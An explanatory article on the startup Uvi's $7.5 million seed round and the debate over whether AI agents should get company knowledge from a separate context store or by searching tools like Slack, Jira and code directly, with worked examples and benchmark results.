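# Uvi's $7.5 million seed round and the dispute over how AI agents should get company knowledge

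## Uvi, its funding round and the problem it addresses

Uvi is a startup that sells software that gives AI agents knowledge about the company using them. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and can use tools, such as search or code. On 14 October 2026, Uvi came out of stealth, the period in which a startup works without publicity, and announced $7.5 million in seed funding. A seed round is usually the first sizeable sum a startup raises from professional investors.

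There is little public information about Uvi, and most of it comes from the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uvi raises $7.5M to give AI agents the company context they lack*, gives the fullest account. CT Innovations and Cardumen led the round, and Mana VC, 91 Ventures and "Gaingles VC" (the article's spelling) also took part. The founders, chief executive Gilad Salinger and chief technology officer Dror Wolmer, plan to spend the money on a team in the United States, sales and further product development.

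Connecticut Innovations, or CT Innovations, is the state's "quasi-public" venture capital arm, with its office in New Haven, according to Hartford Business Journal's *CT Innovations invested $11.3M in early-stage companies in 1Q FY26*. It tends to invest small amounts alongside larger private investors. In the first three months of 2026, it put about $6.0 million into 15 companies and venture funds, an average of $400,000 each, while outside investors added $295.3 million (Connecticut Innovations, 2026). So although it led Uvi's round, it may not have supplied most of the $7.5 million. Stanciuc does not say how the investors split the sum.

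The article also quotes Gwen Cheni, whom it introduces as the head of CT Innovations' "Venture IQ Fund", a name that seems to be a mistake. Connecticut Innovations' own page, *AI/Q Fund*, lists Cheni as the director of a $50 million fund for artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other research-based technology. The fund looks for ventures that will "drive Connecticut and the nation forward", and a startup about to hire in the United States could fit that aim. The article doesn't specify whether Uvi's money came from this fund or whether any of the hiring will happen in Connecticut.

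Cardumen Capital, an Israeli-European firm, raised its second fund to invest in Israeli startups at the seed stage or earlier, according to CTech's *Cardumen Capital raises $120 million for early-stage deep tech fund*. NoCamels reports that the firm dates from 2017, has offices in Tel Aviv and Madrid, and had invested in 32 Israeli startups by the time of its report. Stanciuc does not say where Uvi is based, but Cardumen's focus on Israeli startups and the plan to build a team in the United States suggest that Uvi is Israeli.

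"Gaingles VC" is probably a misspelling of Gaingels, an American investment network for LGBTQ+ investors and their allies. This identification is based on the similarity of the names. ONE's *Gaingels*, an entry in a Spanish government directory of startups, lists the network's Twitter handle as "gaingelsvc", which is the likely origin of the "VC". NVCA, the trade association of American venture capital firms, says Gaingels has invested more than $1 billion in over 2,600 companies.

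The round is modest for its field. Earlier in 2026, three companies with products that serve much the same purpose raised more: Jedify raised $24 million (SiliconANGLE, *Jedify raises $24M to give enterprise AI agents the business context*, 2026), Modus $10 million (Ynetnews, *Israeli AI startup Modus emerges from stealth with $10 million*), and Euno $23 million (The Next Web, *Euno raises $23m to give enterprise AI agents the context they lack*).

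### Why an agent starts without company knowledge

These startups sell company context, which is whatever an agent must know about a particular company to do its work, including past decisions and the reasons for them. A language model does not learn this in training, because developers train models largely on public text, and a company's chat threads, task lists and meeting notes are private. Training also ends before the model goes on sale, so even a model trained on the company's files would lack any decisions made since.

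The model therefore has to receive the information while it works, and it can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often parts of words, and providers usually bill by the token. SiliconANGLE's *Graphon reels in $8.3M for its persistent relational memory platform* (May 2026) put the context window of the most advanced models at 1 million tokens, or a few thousand pages.

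A few thousand pages is a lot of text for one task, but a company produces far more. If 300 employees each wrote 30 chat messages a day, at 20 tokens per message, they would produce 180,000 tokens a day. Chat alone would fill the window during the sixth working day, even without any documents or code, so a person or a system has to choose what goes in.

The context window also does not carry over from one job to the next. It holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its searches. A session does not change the model, and the next session starts with an empty window. Some products save notes from one session and load them into the next, but those notes are already a small store of knowledge outside the model.

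SageOx, another startup in the field, describes a similar practical result. Chowdhry (2026), in *SageOx*, reports the company's claim that agents work in isolated sessions with no lasting memory of earlier decisions or discussions, so teams must keep restating the background and correcting the output by hand. SageOx was announcing a $15 million round and had an incentive to make the problem sound large. The lack of memory follows from how the models work, but how much time companies lose to it is a separate question.

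Suppose a payments company's software waits six hours before retrying a failed transfer, and a manager asks an agent to cut the wait to one hour. The agent finds the number in the code and changes it. But an engineer chose six hours two years ago because a partner bank blocks any account that sends the same request twice within five hours. The engineer explained this in a thread on Slack, the workplace chat service. A colleague then opened a ticket containing only "set retry to 6h" in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and the code contains only the number. Without the Slack thread in its context window, the agent has no reason to leave the number alone. Uvi describes this kind of trail, in which a decision may begin in Slack, pass through Jira and end in code.

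### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Software can fetch the thread through a connector, a link that lets a program read from a tool such as Slack or Jira. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI product with a tool, so five AI products and twenty tools required a hundred connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, reduces this work. If each product and each tool supports the standard, developers need only twenty-five pieces of software instead of a hundred.

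Under MCP, a small program called a server connects to the tool and offers a list of operations, such as "search messages" or "open ticket", each with a description. The agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model's output includes a request for an operation, the software forwards it to the server, which carries out the operation and returns the result. The software then adds the result to the context window as more tokens, and the model continues from there.

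With all this, the agent can reach the Slack thread, but it still has no reason to look for it. In the example, the request mentioned neither the bank nor the thread, and a search for "retry" might return hundreds of messages, most of them unrelated.

A connector can also serve a different purpose. The documentation of Unique, which sells an AI platform to organisations, separates "tool connectors", which plug into a hub for MCP, from "knowledge sources" such as Confluence and Google Drive, which feed a knowledge base. A tool connector lets the agent consult the source during the task, while a knowledge source feeds a store that the agent consults later. Much of the argument between Uvi and its competitors is about which of the two a company should rely on, though one product can contain both.

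Neither kind of connector can retrieve what nobody wrote down. Fortune (2026), in an article on the Munich startup Interloom, suggests that much, perhaps most, of the knowledge agents need in companies is unwritten. Some of it is professional intuition that even experts could not fully put into words. If the engineer had explained the six-hour wait only over lunch, an agent with access to every company system would still get the change wrong. Every approach that relies on existing records, including Uvi's, has this limit, though meeting notes and recordings may reduce it somewhat.

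### What Uvi says its product does

According to the company, its software connects scattered information about a decision so that an agent can work out what people decided and why. It draws on Slack, Jira, codebases, meeting notes, shared documents in Confluence and "coding sessions", which are presumably logs of programmers' work with AI coding tools. If so, they would be useful because a programmer often tells a coding tool why a change is necessary and then records only the change. The agents can run on any of several models, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT.

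Stanciuc reports three further claims. One, from Uvi, is that each answer comes with its original source. In the payments example, a good answer would link to the engineer's thread so the manager could check whether the bank's rule still applied. However, a link does not guarantee that the answer represents the source correctly or that the source is up to date.

The company also says that employees see only information they already have access to. This is hard to ensure because Slack, Jira and a code repository each have their own permissions, the rules for which person or agent may read which item, and an account of one decision may combine material from all of them. If the reason for a decision is in a private Slack channel, the software must withhold it from an employee who may read only the ticket and the code. Uvi has to do this correctly for every question, and the article does not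 explain how.

Finally, Uvi claims that because the knowledge sits outside any single model, a company can change models without having to teach the new one about the business. This is true of any external store. If a company instead trained a model further on its own documents, the result would be tied to that model, and the company would have to repeat the work for the next one. Being able to switch is useful because leading developers release new models every few months. It also means the company doesn't depend on one model maker, though it may come to depend on the maker of the store instead. Stanciuc does not report whether customers can take their stored knowledge with them if they leave Uvi.

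### Reported customers and missing details

The article names three users of Uvi, which are the insurer Lemonade, the work software company monday.com, and the payments company Melio, which the accounting software group Xero bought for $2.5 billion in 2025. These are established businesses, and two of them handle sensitive financial data, so their willingness to try the product is some evidence in its favor. But the article quotes nobody from the three companies and cites no public statement by them about their use of it. It also leaves out whether they pay for Uvi, how many of their employees or agents use it, and what they use it for, so their use could be anything from a trial in one engineering team to a contract for the whole company.

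Monday.com also stands out on the list because it sells software in which companies record their work, and makers of such software could offer agents this context directly.

Stanciuc gives no valuation, revenue or contract sizes for Uvi, which is ordinary for a company at this stage. Interloom did not disclose its valuation when it raised $16.5 million, according to Fortune, and Euno has yet to disclose its revenue, according to The Next Web. The lack of technical detail is a bigger obstacle to judging the product. The article does not explain how Uvi's software picks a decision out of a long thread, what form it stores the decision in, or what happens to the stored version when the company later changes that decision. It also does not mention MCP. The only performance evidence it gives is Uvi's own test of the cost and speed of answers, with no figure for how many were right. Comparable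 systems with published designs are a better guide to how such a product works.

Cheni says that every large company CT Innovations talks to has spent "a year and a real budget" on building context for its agents, and that most remain far from the goal. As an investor in the round, Cheni is not a neutral source. If the claim is accurate, companies want this enough to pay for it, which is good news for Uvi. But a year of funded work has mostly failed to produce it, which suggests that the problem may be hard for a small startup too.

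Companies can choose among three competing ways to solve this problem. Uvi and its direct rivals sell a context layer, software that gathers company context in a store outside the model and serves it to agents on request. Advocates of live search would skip the store and have the agent query the company's own tools when a question comes up. Makers of work tools and AI models offer to supply the context through products that many companies already use.

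## The case for a separate store of company knowledge

The argument for a context layer starts from the fact that business software records decisions but usually not the reasons for them. A sales program stores the final price and a support program stores the escalated ticket, but the reason for the discount or the escalation usually stays in a chat thread, a phone call or somebody's memory. Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital made the best-known version of this argument in a December 2025 essay, *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*. According to Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, other venture capitalists then "rushed in", and several software companies hurried to position themselves in the new market.

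Gupta and Garg call the missing account a "decision trace". A decision record, to use a plainer name, stores who decided what, when and why, with links to the sources. Records linked across a company's systems form what Gupta and Garg call a "context graph", in which an employee or an agent can look up how the company handled similar cases.

XMPro, an industrial software vendor, illustrates how a record differs from a rule. A rule might tell an agent to call maintenance when a machine's vibration exceeds 7.1 millimetres per second, so an agent with only the rule would wait at 6.8. A record might show that the crew called maintenance at 6.8, partly because a similar machine had failed at 6.9 in the previous quarter.

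The essay also makes a prediction about business. In a follow-up for Foundation Capital, *Context graphs, one month in*, Garg points out that Salesforce, Workday and SAP grew large by holding the authoritative records of customers, employees and operations. Garg expects the next generation of large software companies to hold the reasoning that connects those records to action. Both authors are investors who stand to profit if the prediction is right. Garg names five companies in the firm's portfolio that are building context graphs, and the two wrote the firm's announcement of its investment in one of them, Maximor. Stanciuc does not list the firm among Uvi's investors.

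Critics of the essay replied that software can't capture why people decide something, because intentions are in their heads. Garg largely concedes this, but argues that software can record the policy someone applied, the evidence they consulted and the exception they granted, then infer the reasons from patterns over many cases. That could work for discounts, which a sales team grants every week, but it would not work for a decision a company makes only once, since a single case has no pattern.

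The other objection is that better models will work out good behavior for themselves, so nobody needs to write down a company's habits. Garg's counterexample is a company that always gives healthcare customers an extra 10% off because their purchasing process is so slow. An agent couldn't work out that figure by reasoning alone. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the agent needs the information, which it might also find by searching the company's messages, without a separate store.

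### From a Slack thread to an answer

There is no public description of Uvi's architecture, but any context layer that draws on chat, tickets and code must do roughly the same work. Another setting at the payments company from the earlier example makes its transfer service retry a failed transfer three times and then stop. An engineer, Dana Levi, explained why on Slack, writing, "Bank cuts us off at five sends per transfer." A minute later Levi added, "Let's resend three times and leave one for support." The first request and three retries make four sends, so support staff can still send a fifth by hand. Levi then opened a Jira ticket, PAY-212, containing only "max retries 3", and changed one line of code two days later. Now a manager asks an agent to raise the number of retries to five.

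Connectors copy the thread, the ticket and the code change into the store long before that request, along with their authors, dates, links and read permissions. The software splits long texts into pieces so that a search can return a passage instead of a whole channel. Where it splits them matters, because if every Slack message became its own piece, the decision would be in one piece and the bank's limit in another.

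The software then indexes the pieces, usually in two ways. Keyword search ranks them by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well for exact strings such as "PAY-212", but a search for "retry" would miss the thread because Levi wrote "resend". Embedding search covers such cases. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software also computes a list for the query and returns the pieces whose lists are closest to it. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

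Next, the software has to recognise when two items concern the same person or project. Levi may be "dlevi" on Slack, "Dana Levi" in Jira and an email address in the code history. Engineers and the support team may also use different names for the service. *Agentic Context Management* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, gives the example of a document that one team calls a "PR FAQ" and another a "6-pager". The software can also wrongly merge items that concern different things. If the company's card service has its own retry limit, the software must keep that limit separate from the other service's.

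A language model then reads the related pieces and extracts a decision record. In the example, it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | The transfer service retries a failed transfer three times, then stops |
| Reason | The partner bank accepts five requests per transfer; four automatic ones leave one for support staff |
| Decided by | Dana Levi, payments engineer |
| Date | 12 March 2025 |
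| Sources | Slack thread of 12 March; Jira ticket PAY-212; code change of 14 March |
| Depends on | The bank's limit of five requests |
| Status | In force; no later decision found |

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, looked for the material for such a record in 63 code changes from five open-source projects. They read the programmer's note on each change, along with linked problem reports, review discussions and comments in the code. They found the goal of the change in 61 cases, but the need for it in only 34 and the rejected alternatives in nine. They found no stated constraints, the category in which they would probably have put the bank's limit. In 24 of the 34 cases, the need appeared only outside the programmer's note. For instance, one note gave the goal as "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN is a feature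 of encrypted connections), while the reason, a bug that made programs crash, was in two problem reports.

Garg also claims that decision traces "can't be reconstructed after the fact", so software has to be present when people decide. If that were always true, it would count against Uvi, whose product, as Stanciuc describes it, mostly reads existing records. But for the changes that Sun and colleagues studied, a reader could recover the need about half the time and the alternatives in one case out of seven. They left out chat because they found no public chat channels for these projects. Including a company's Slack messages might raise both shares.

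Extraction also introduces errors. Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that uses a 2025 OpenAI model to find sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative. In a test on 50 of the changes, it found 93.2% of the sentences that human readers had marked, but only 51.4% of its picks were right. Raters judged the summaries it then wrote to be accurate, and newer models may be more precise. But a wrong pick can do harm in a store of decisions, for example if the store records a colleague's rejected suggestion of four retries as the decision.

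Once the record exists, the software links it to the people, tickets and code it concerns. These links form a knowledge graph, a database of things and the labelled connections between them, such as "PAY-212 carries out this decision". Neo4j, which sells graph databases, describes a context graph as a knowledge graph for decision traces and contrasts it with an audit log, which lists only actions. Some links are easy to find because programmers often put a ticket's number in the note on a code change. But when Sun and colleagues' software collected 114 problem reports and proposed changes by following explicit references like these, 41 turned out to be mainly about something else.

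When the manager's request arrives, the agent sends a query to the context layer, often through MCP. The software searches its index, follows the links from the best matches and returns a few records that take up little of the context window. The agent can then reply that five retries would make six requests, one more than the bank accepts, and link to Levi's thread. This works only if the agent sends the query, but a company can instruct its agents to do so before they change any setting. Because the record links to the line of code, a query that names the setting will find it.

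### A shared memory for coding agents at SAP

In *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026) describe a working system at SAP, the business software company where they both work. The system stores lessons about topics like internal programming languages, local conventions and recent fixes, so programmers and their agents don't have to keep rediscovering them.

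The system collects lessons while people work. A coding assistant keeps notes on its project in a folder of text files. When it finishes a task, a script compares the folder with an earlier copy. If something has changed, the script asks the programmer for permission to send the changed lines to the shared store, along with the nearest headings and up to five lines on either side. Dhanyamraju and Raghav contrast this with CQ, a system from Mozilla AI in which the agent itself has to propose a lesson, which it may never do if it is busy with a coding task.

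On the server, a language model turns each contribution into question-and-answer pairs, with any caveats and a working example copied from the original. It produces nothing if it finds no reusable lesson. Further steps tag each pair by tool and type of knowledge, scan it for passwords, personal data and unsafe code, and compare it with similar pairs to remove duplicates. They can also link it to related pairs, such as a prerequisite or an alternative.

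The question-and-answer format helps with search, since raw notes seldom resemble the questions people later ask. The system computes separate embeddings for the question and the answer, each with 1,536 numbers. It weights keyword search and embedding search equally, and gives a match with the question a weight of 0.7 and a match with the answer 0.3. The fast mode returns five pairs by default. A slower mode collects at least 20 candidates and uses a second model to reorder them. The slowest mode follows links from pair to pair and writes an answer with citations.

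Each pair also has a trust score from 0 to 10. A working example is worth 2 points, caveats 1 and recency up to 1, while votes from agents add up to 4 and votes from people up to 2. To keep a few early votes from dominating, the system multiplies the maximum for each group of voters by

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

where v is the number of votes, R is the share of them that are positive, C is 0.5, and m is 10 for agents and 3 for people. With no votes, B is 0.5. A new pair with an example and caveats therefore starts at 7.0, and three positive votes from agents and one from a person raise it only to 7.71. Age counts for little, because the point for recency shrinks to zero over two years and the rest of the score stays the same. If the bank changed its limit, the old answer about retries would keep a fairly high score until someone voted it down.

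By 22 July 2026, selected teams at SAP had contributed 900 lessons. Of these, 483 produced at least one stored pair and 417 produced none. Dhanyamraju and Raghav can't yet tell which step removed the 417, but developers who reviewed some of them found that nearly all repeated existing knowledge. The store held 1,144 pairs covering 35 tools and frameworks, with 7,863 links between them, or about seven per pair.

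The two also tested the security scan on 56 invented cases, 33 of which contained a risk such as a password. They ran the set three times, for 168 decisions. The scan acted as intended in 80.4% of them and was too cautious in the rest. It never let unsafe content through without a change or a warning. But the system's own developers wrote both the cases and the criteria for passing, so the result shows that the scan works as designed but is only weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker.

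All these figures describe what the system stores and filters. Dhanyamraju and Raghav have not yet measured whether its searches return relevant pairs, whether agents write better code with them, or whether a high trust score means a useful answer. The system does not read Slack, so it would have missed Levi's decision unless a coding assistant had written the decision into its notes.

### A catalogue of business rules at Cognizant

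The IT services company Cognizant built its store for a very different kind of material: documents about software. *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which covered 241 code repositories and 18 services. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching text for a model to use in its answer.) Seven agents had already read the code and written several thousand documents on its business rules, the steps users go through and the conditions each feature must meet. The team then had to make these documents searchable.

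The services used the same words for different things. Rules about an "offer" decided who was eligible in the ordering service, which offers were valid in the catalogue and which discount applied in billing. A process such as placing an order involved well over a thousand rules, many with nearly identical wording. An embedding search could return a plausible rule from the wrong service with a high similarity score, and the agent would have no sign of the error.

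One standard remedy is to define every term and how it relates to the others, but the team judged that this would take most of the project and be out of date by the next release. Having a model build a knowledge graph from the text would not have helped either, because the model would have had to decide whether two mentions of "offer" meant the same thing, which was the original problem.

Instead, the team sorted the documents without reading them. The agents that wrote the documents had labelled each one with its service, subject area, feature and type. Ordinary software used these labels to rename each document, enter it in a register, place it in a graph and save it in a matching folder. Each node of the graph holds the documents on one feature of one service. The graph is a hypergraph, so one connection can join more than two nodes and represent, for example, an order that passes through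 ordering, the catalogue and billing.

Agrawal and colleagues show how this works with the query "offer rejected as ineligible during order submission". A small model first classifies the question as one about rules in the ordering service. An index of business terms finds three nodes for "offer", and the software keeps only the one for ordering, which leads to nine documents. Keyword and embedding search within those nine finds a rule that hides an offer when an earlier order is still pending. A nearly identical rule from the catalogue can't outrank it because that rule isn't in the nine documents. A language model then checks whether the results are enough to answer the question. If not, the search widens to the whole collection to guard against mistakes in the earlier steps.

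Each answer includes references from the rule back to the code, which developers can follow to check a proposed cause. Agrawal and colleagues call this the most important factor in getting people to use the system. The references are similar to the source links that Uvi promises.

The team built the store in under a week, not counting the time spent extracting the documents. An agent has since used it to analyse more than 100 faults in live software, and the developers responsible for each service reviewed every analysis. An earlier version had only logs and past tickets, and developers found its output too vague because logs show where software failed but not what it should have done. The new version distinguishes cases where it can propose a fix from those where a particular piece of evidence is missing or a technical obstacle kept it from collecting evidence. Another agent traced 35 failures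 that appeared during releases to specific rules, user processes or services.

These results suggest that the store was useful, but Agrawal and colleagues do not report how many of the analyses the developers accepted or give any figures for the earlier version. The new agent also queries the ticket system and logs directly, through MCP, so the store was only one of its sources. The team is still measuring how often a search finds the rule from the right service and how often the agent has to widen the search. It has not separately measured how many documents are in the right place, and it reports no response times, saying only that speed has not been a problem.

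The method's main limit for Uvi is its need for documents with reliable labels. The paper's documents had them because software wrote them. Agrawal and colleagues say that with documents written by people, the system would have to work out the labels from the content, which would bring back the work they wanted to avoid. Slack threads and meeting notes are documents of this kind. The store would also have been little help with Levi's decision. Documents drawn from code would show that the service retries three times, but the reason was never in the code.

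### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

*Agentic Context Management* presents records of decisions as the next step for stores of company knowledge, but concedes that most decisions go unrecorded. It adds that the reasons people do write down are often justifications they came up with afterwards.

Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, studying how to record "design rationale", the reasoning behind a design. The planning theorist Horst Rittel developed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which sets out a debate as issues, possible positions and the arguments for and against them. In a later notation, Questions, Options and Criteria, Levi would have entered the question of how many retries to allow, the options of three or four, and the criterion that support staff must have one request left.

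Few such systems caught on. In 2006, Horner and Atwood, in *Design Rationale*, asked why far more papers described these systems than reported success with them. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of recording reasons as decisions are made. During routine work, designers see no need to write down their reasons. When something goes wrong, they need all their attention for the problem, and stopping to record their thinking can make the solution worse. Many decisions also happen in informal conversations where nobody takes notes, and some knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. Even designers who are willing to record their reasons can't predict what later readers will want to know.

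Researchers tried to reduce the effort. *A Comparative Study on Cost and Benefit of Capturing Design Rationale* (2004) describes a system that drew the reasons from e-mails, which people had to annotate, and already refers to a "capture bottleneck". The review *Design rationale* (2008) found that many, if not most, of the field's projects had received little or no testing with real data or users. After more than 30 years of research, it was still unclear whether the records were worth collecting.

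A language model can read an ordinary conversation and fill in the fields, so Levi would not have to learn a notation or stop work to use it. The benefit is still uncertain, and the SAP team has not yet measured it for its own system. Models can't extract tacit knowledge from a conversation that never mentions it.

One response is to ask people. MIT CSAIL's *Sovara Labs* describes a startup whose software detects when an agent lacks knowledge and sends an employee a specific question through Slack, Jira or a similar tool. In the example, an agent that found the number three but no reason for it could ask Levi before changing anything. This still interrupts Levi's work, but only when someone needs the answer, and the question shows what they need to know. It fails if Levi has left the company or no longer remembers.

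The other response is to capture reasons as the work happens, as SAP's system does with its assistants' notes. This may get easier as agents take over more of the work. If Levi had told a coding agent, "Only three retries, the bank cuts us off at five", the session log would have contained the reason. But this only helps with decisions people make while working with an agent. For older decisions, a company still depends on what its employees happened to write down or can remember.

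## The case for letting agents search company tools directly

A Slack thread explains Levi's three retries, and advocates of live search see no need to copy it into another system. An agent with search tools for Slack, Jira and the code can look for the thread when the manager asks for the change.

Searching tools directly spares the company a second lasting copy of its messages and code, which somebody would have to secure. The model's provider still receives some of this data, but only what the agent retrieves into the context window for each task. The answers also reflect what is in the tools now. If Levi wrote on Slack this morning that the bank had raised its limit to eight, the agent could find the message immediately, while a context layer would have it only after it had copied the message and updated the record.

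Permissions are simpler too. If the agent signs in to Slack with the manager's account, Slack returns only messages the manager may read, and no other software has to reproduce Slack's rules. The company loses this advantage if it gives all its agents one shared account with wide access.

Direct search also improves when the model does, with little extra work by the company. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) gave agents 140 questions about research projects to answer by searching a Slack workspace and code repositories. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 42% with the model Claude Opus 4.6, 56% with Opus 4.7 and 73% with Opus 5.5. An agent that reads from a context layer also improves with a new model, but the records stay as an older model wrote them until someone pays to extract them again.

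### The search loop, step by step

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as using tools "in a loop". In live search, the model writes a query, reads the results and either writes another query or answers. The queries aren't fixed in advance, so the model can use what it finds in one search to choose the next.

Suppose the manager asks such an agent to raise the number of retries to five. A successful search might go like this:

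1. The agent searches the code for "retries" and finds the line that sets the maximum to three.
2. It looks up the history of that line. Dana Levi changed it on 14 March 2025, with the note "PAY-212".
3. It opens PAY-212 in Jira and finds only "max retries 3", Levi's name and the date, 12 March.
4. It searches Slack for "PAY-212" and then for "retries". Neither search finds the thread, because Levi wrote "resend" and opened the ticket only afterwards.
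5. It asks Slack for everything Levi posted on 12 March and reads, "Bank cuts us off at five sends per transfer."
6. It warns the manager about the bank's limit and links to the thread.

The first three steps are easy because each result contains an exact name or number to search for next. The fifth step is harder because the agent has to respond to the failed search by trying something else. It also needs some luck. If a colleague had opened the ticket a week later, searching for Levi's name and the date would not have found the thread, and the agent would have had to guess a word like "resend" or "bank".

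The agent might also stop after the first step, because the manager asked for a new number, not the history of the old one. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation, divides the agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying the result, for instance by running tests. Here the tests could well pass, since nothing in the code mentions the bank. *Era by Eon* (2026), a test with data from an invented company, includes questions that depend on "hidden knowledge", meaning facts that are needed for the answer but not given in the question. On two of these questions, agents answered correctly in only 1 of 84 runs.

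Li, Mao and colleagues read their agents' searches and found two mistakes that matter for the payments company. Some agents treated a search that found no matching words as evidence that something had not happened, which is the mistake an agent would make after step 4. Others found a plausible answer in one channel and checked it only against nearby messages, so they missed later evidence in another channel. An agent that did this would quote Levi's limit of five even if the bank had since raised it.

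The best agent on *SlackBench*, Google's Antigravity with the model Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80%, and most agents scored below 66%. Three researchers who could use AI tools averaged 84.5%. On the 58 questions that asked for a specific piece of information, people scored 91% and the best agent 81%. The gap may be wider in a real company, because the benchmark's workspace held only about 3,000 messages. At 30 messages each, 300 employees would write three times that many in a day.

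### Why coding agents search without an index

The best-known examples of live search are coding agents. Cline, which makes one, explained its choice in a 2025 post, *Why Cline Doesn't Index Your Codebase*. An index splits code into pieces, so a function, the places that call it and the reason it exists may end up far apart. The index also goes out of date as programmers change the code, and it is another copy of valuable code to protect. Cline's agent instead opens a file, follows its references to other files and continues from there. Cline concedes that an index can save tokens, but argues that understanding the code is worth the extra expense.

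Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) makes a similar case. Claude Code searches the files on the programmer's own machine with tools such as grep, a standard program that prints every line containing a given string. An index might instead return a function under a name the team changed two weeks earlier, with no sign that the name is out of date.

Anthropic seems to have reached this view by trying the alternative. *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead*, a post on Vadim's blog, reports that Boris Cherny, the engineer who built Claude Code, said early versions used a database of embeddings on the user's machine, and that the team dropped it because live search consistently did better. jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025) gives a similar secondhand account. Anthropic has not published the tests.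 It also earns more when agents read more, because it sells tokens.

GitHub, by contrast, added embedding search to its Copilot coding agent. The company reports in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) that tasks took only 2% less time, with no change in quality.

However, code suits live search unusually well. A program must call a function by its exact name, and files list the other files they use, so an agent can search for exact matches to get from one file to the next. People on Slack don't have to use exact names, so Levi could write "resend" for "retry" and everyone in the channel would understand.

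Even for code, Anthropic says live search works best when the agent starts with enough context to know where to look. It advises companies to write short CLAUDE.md files, which Claude Code loads automatically, with general guidance at the top of the codebase and local conventions in each folder. One line about the bank's limit in the payments folder's file would have settled the manager's request. But these files are a small store of company knowledge that employees maintain by hand. Someone has to know the line is worth writing, and Anthropic recommends reviewing the whole set-up every three to six months.

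### Agent search against prepared indexes

Several teams have compared the two methods directly. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) tested one model with either an embedding index or simple keyword tools for a folder of documents. Across five sets of documents, the agent with keyword tools averaged 91% of the index's score for correct answers and 88% of its score for finding the right passages. It did better than the index on a sixth set, companies' financial filings. The study used Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model that was much worse at using tools than current models.

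A newer model did better without the index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of web documents. It answered 69% correctly with embedding search and 80%, at lower cost, with grep and other command-line tools. The gain came mainly from making better use of the documents it found, rather than finding more of the right ones, because the agent could search inside a document for an exact phrase and read the lines around it.

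The closest test for chat comes from the consulting firm PwC. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) asked 116 questions about long conversation histories. They paired five models with several harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions, run its tools and return the results. When results went straight into the context window, grep beat embedding search in all ten pairings, by 2 to 23 percentage points.

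That result is weaker than it sounds. In five of the ten pairings, the harness gave the agent 15 results from embedding search before it started, even when it could use only grep afterwards. The choice of harness also mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93% in one harness and 77% in another. When the software saved results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search did better in half the pairings. The questions also often depended on exact dates, numbers and phrases, which favours grep. Sen and colleagues point out that grep returns nothing if the agent never guesses a distinctive piece of the wording.

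The largest test on company material is less favourable to live search. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team that mostly works at Onyx, an AI software company. The team generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional technology company, including Slack messages, emails, tickets and meeting transcripts, and wrote 500 questions about them. They compared a keyword index, an embedding index and an agent that searched the files with command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question.

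| Result | Keyword index | Embedding index | Agent searching files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed documents found, all questions | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Needed documents found, questions that avoid the documents' wording | 43.2% | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Needed documents found, questions that need every relevant document | 46.5% | 33.4% | 59.0% |
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Irrelevant documents returned per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

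The agent did best when a question needed every relevant document, because finding one could lead it to others nearby. All three methods did badly when questions and documents used different words for the same thing, such as "retry" and "resend". Embedding search should have helped most there, but it came last. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues suggest that embedding models were trained on little text like the project names, tickets and chat that fill company systems. In *Agentic Context Management*, by contrast, embedding search was far better than keyword search at finding code from a plain-language description, but much worse on science questions.

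A live agent can use both a loop and an index, though. Slack and Jira already have their own search indexes, which their makers keep up to date. An agent that queries them gets the speed of an index and can still try again when a search fails. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built such a loop on top of existing company search software. In their tests on public collections, the biggest gain, a 5.9-fold improvement, came from letting the model search repeatedly instead of once.

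Researchers who began with plain file search are also moving toward combining it with an index. *GrepSeek* (2026) reports that the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues can take up to an hour per question. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes later systems that first use an index to narrow a large collection, then let the agent search the remaining files directly.

### Keeping the loop small

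Every round adds text to the context window, which costs money and can make the important passages harder to find. The window also contains text before the search begins, because the model needs a description of each tool. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, the descriptions for GitHub take up about 26,000 tokens, those for Slack 21,000 and those for Jira 17,000. With all three, the payments agent would have about 64,000 tokens in its window before it read the manager's request.

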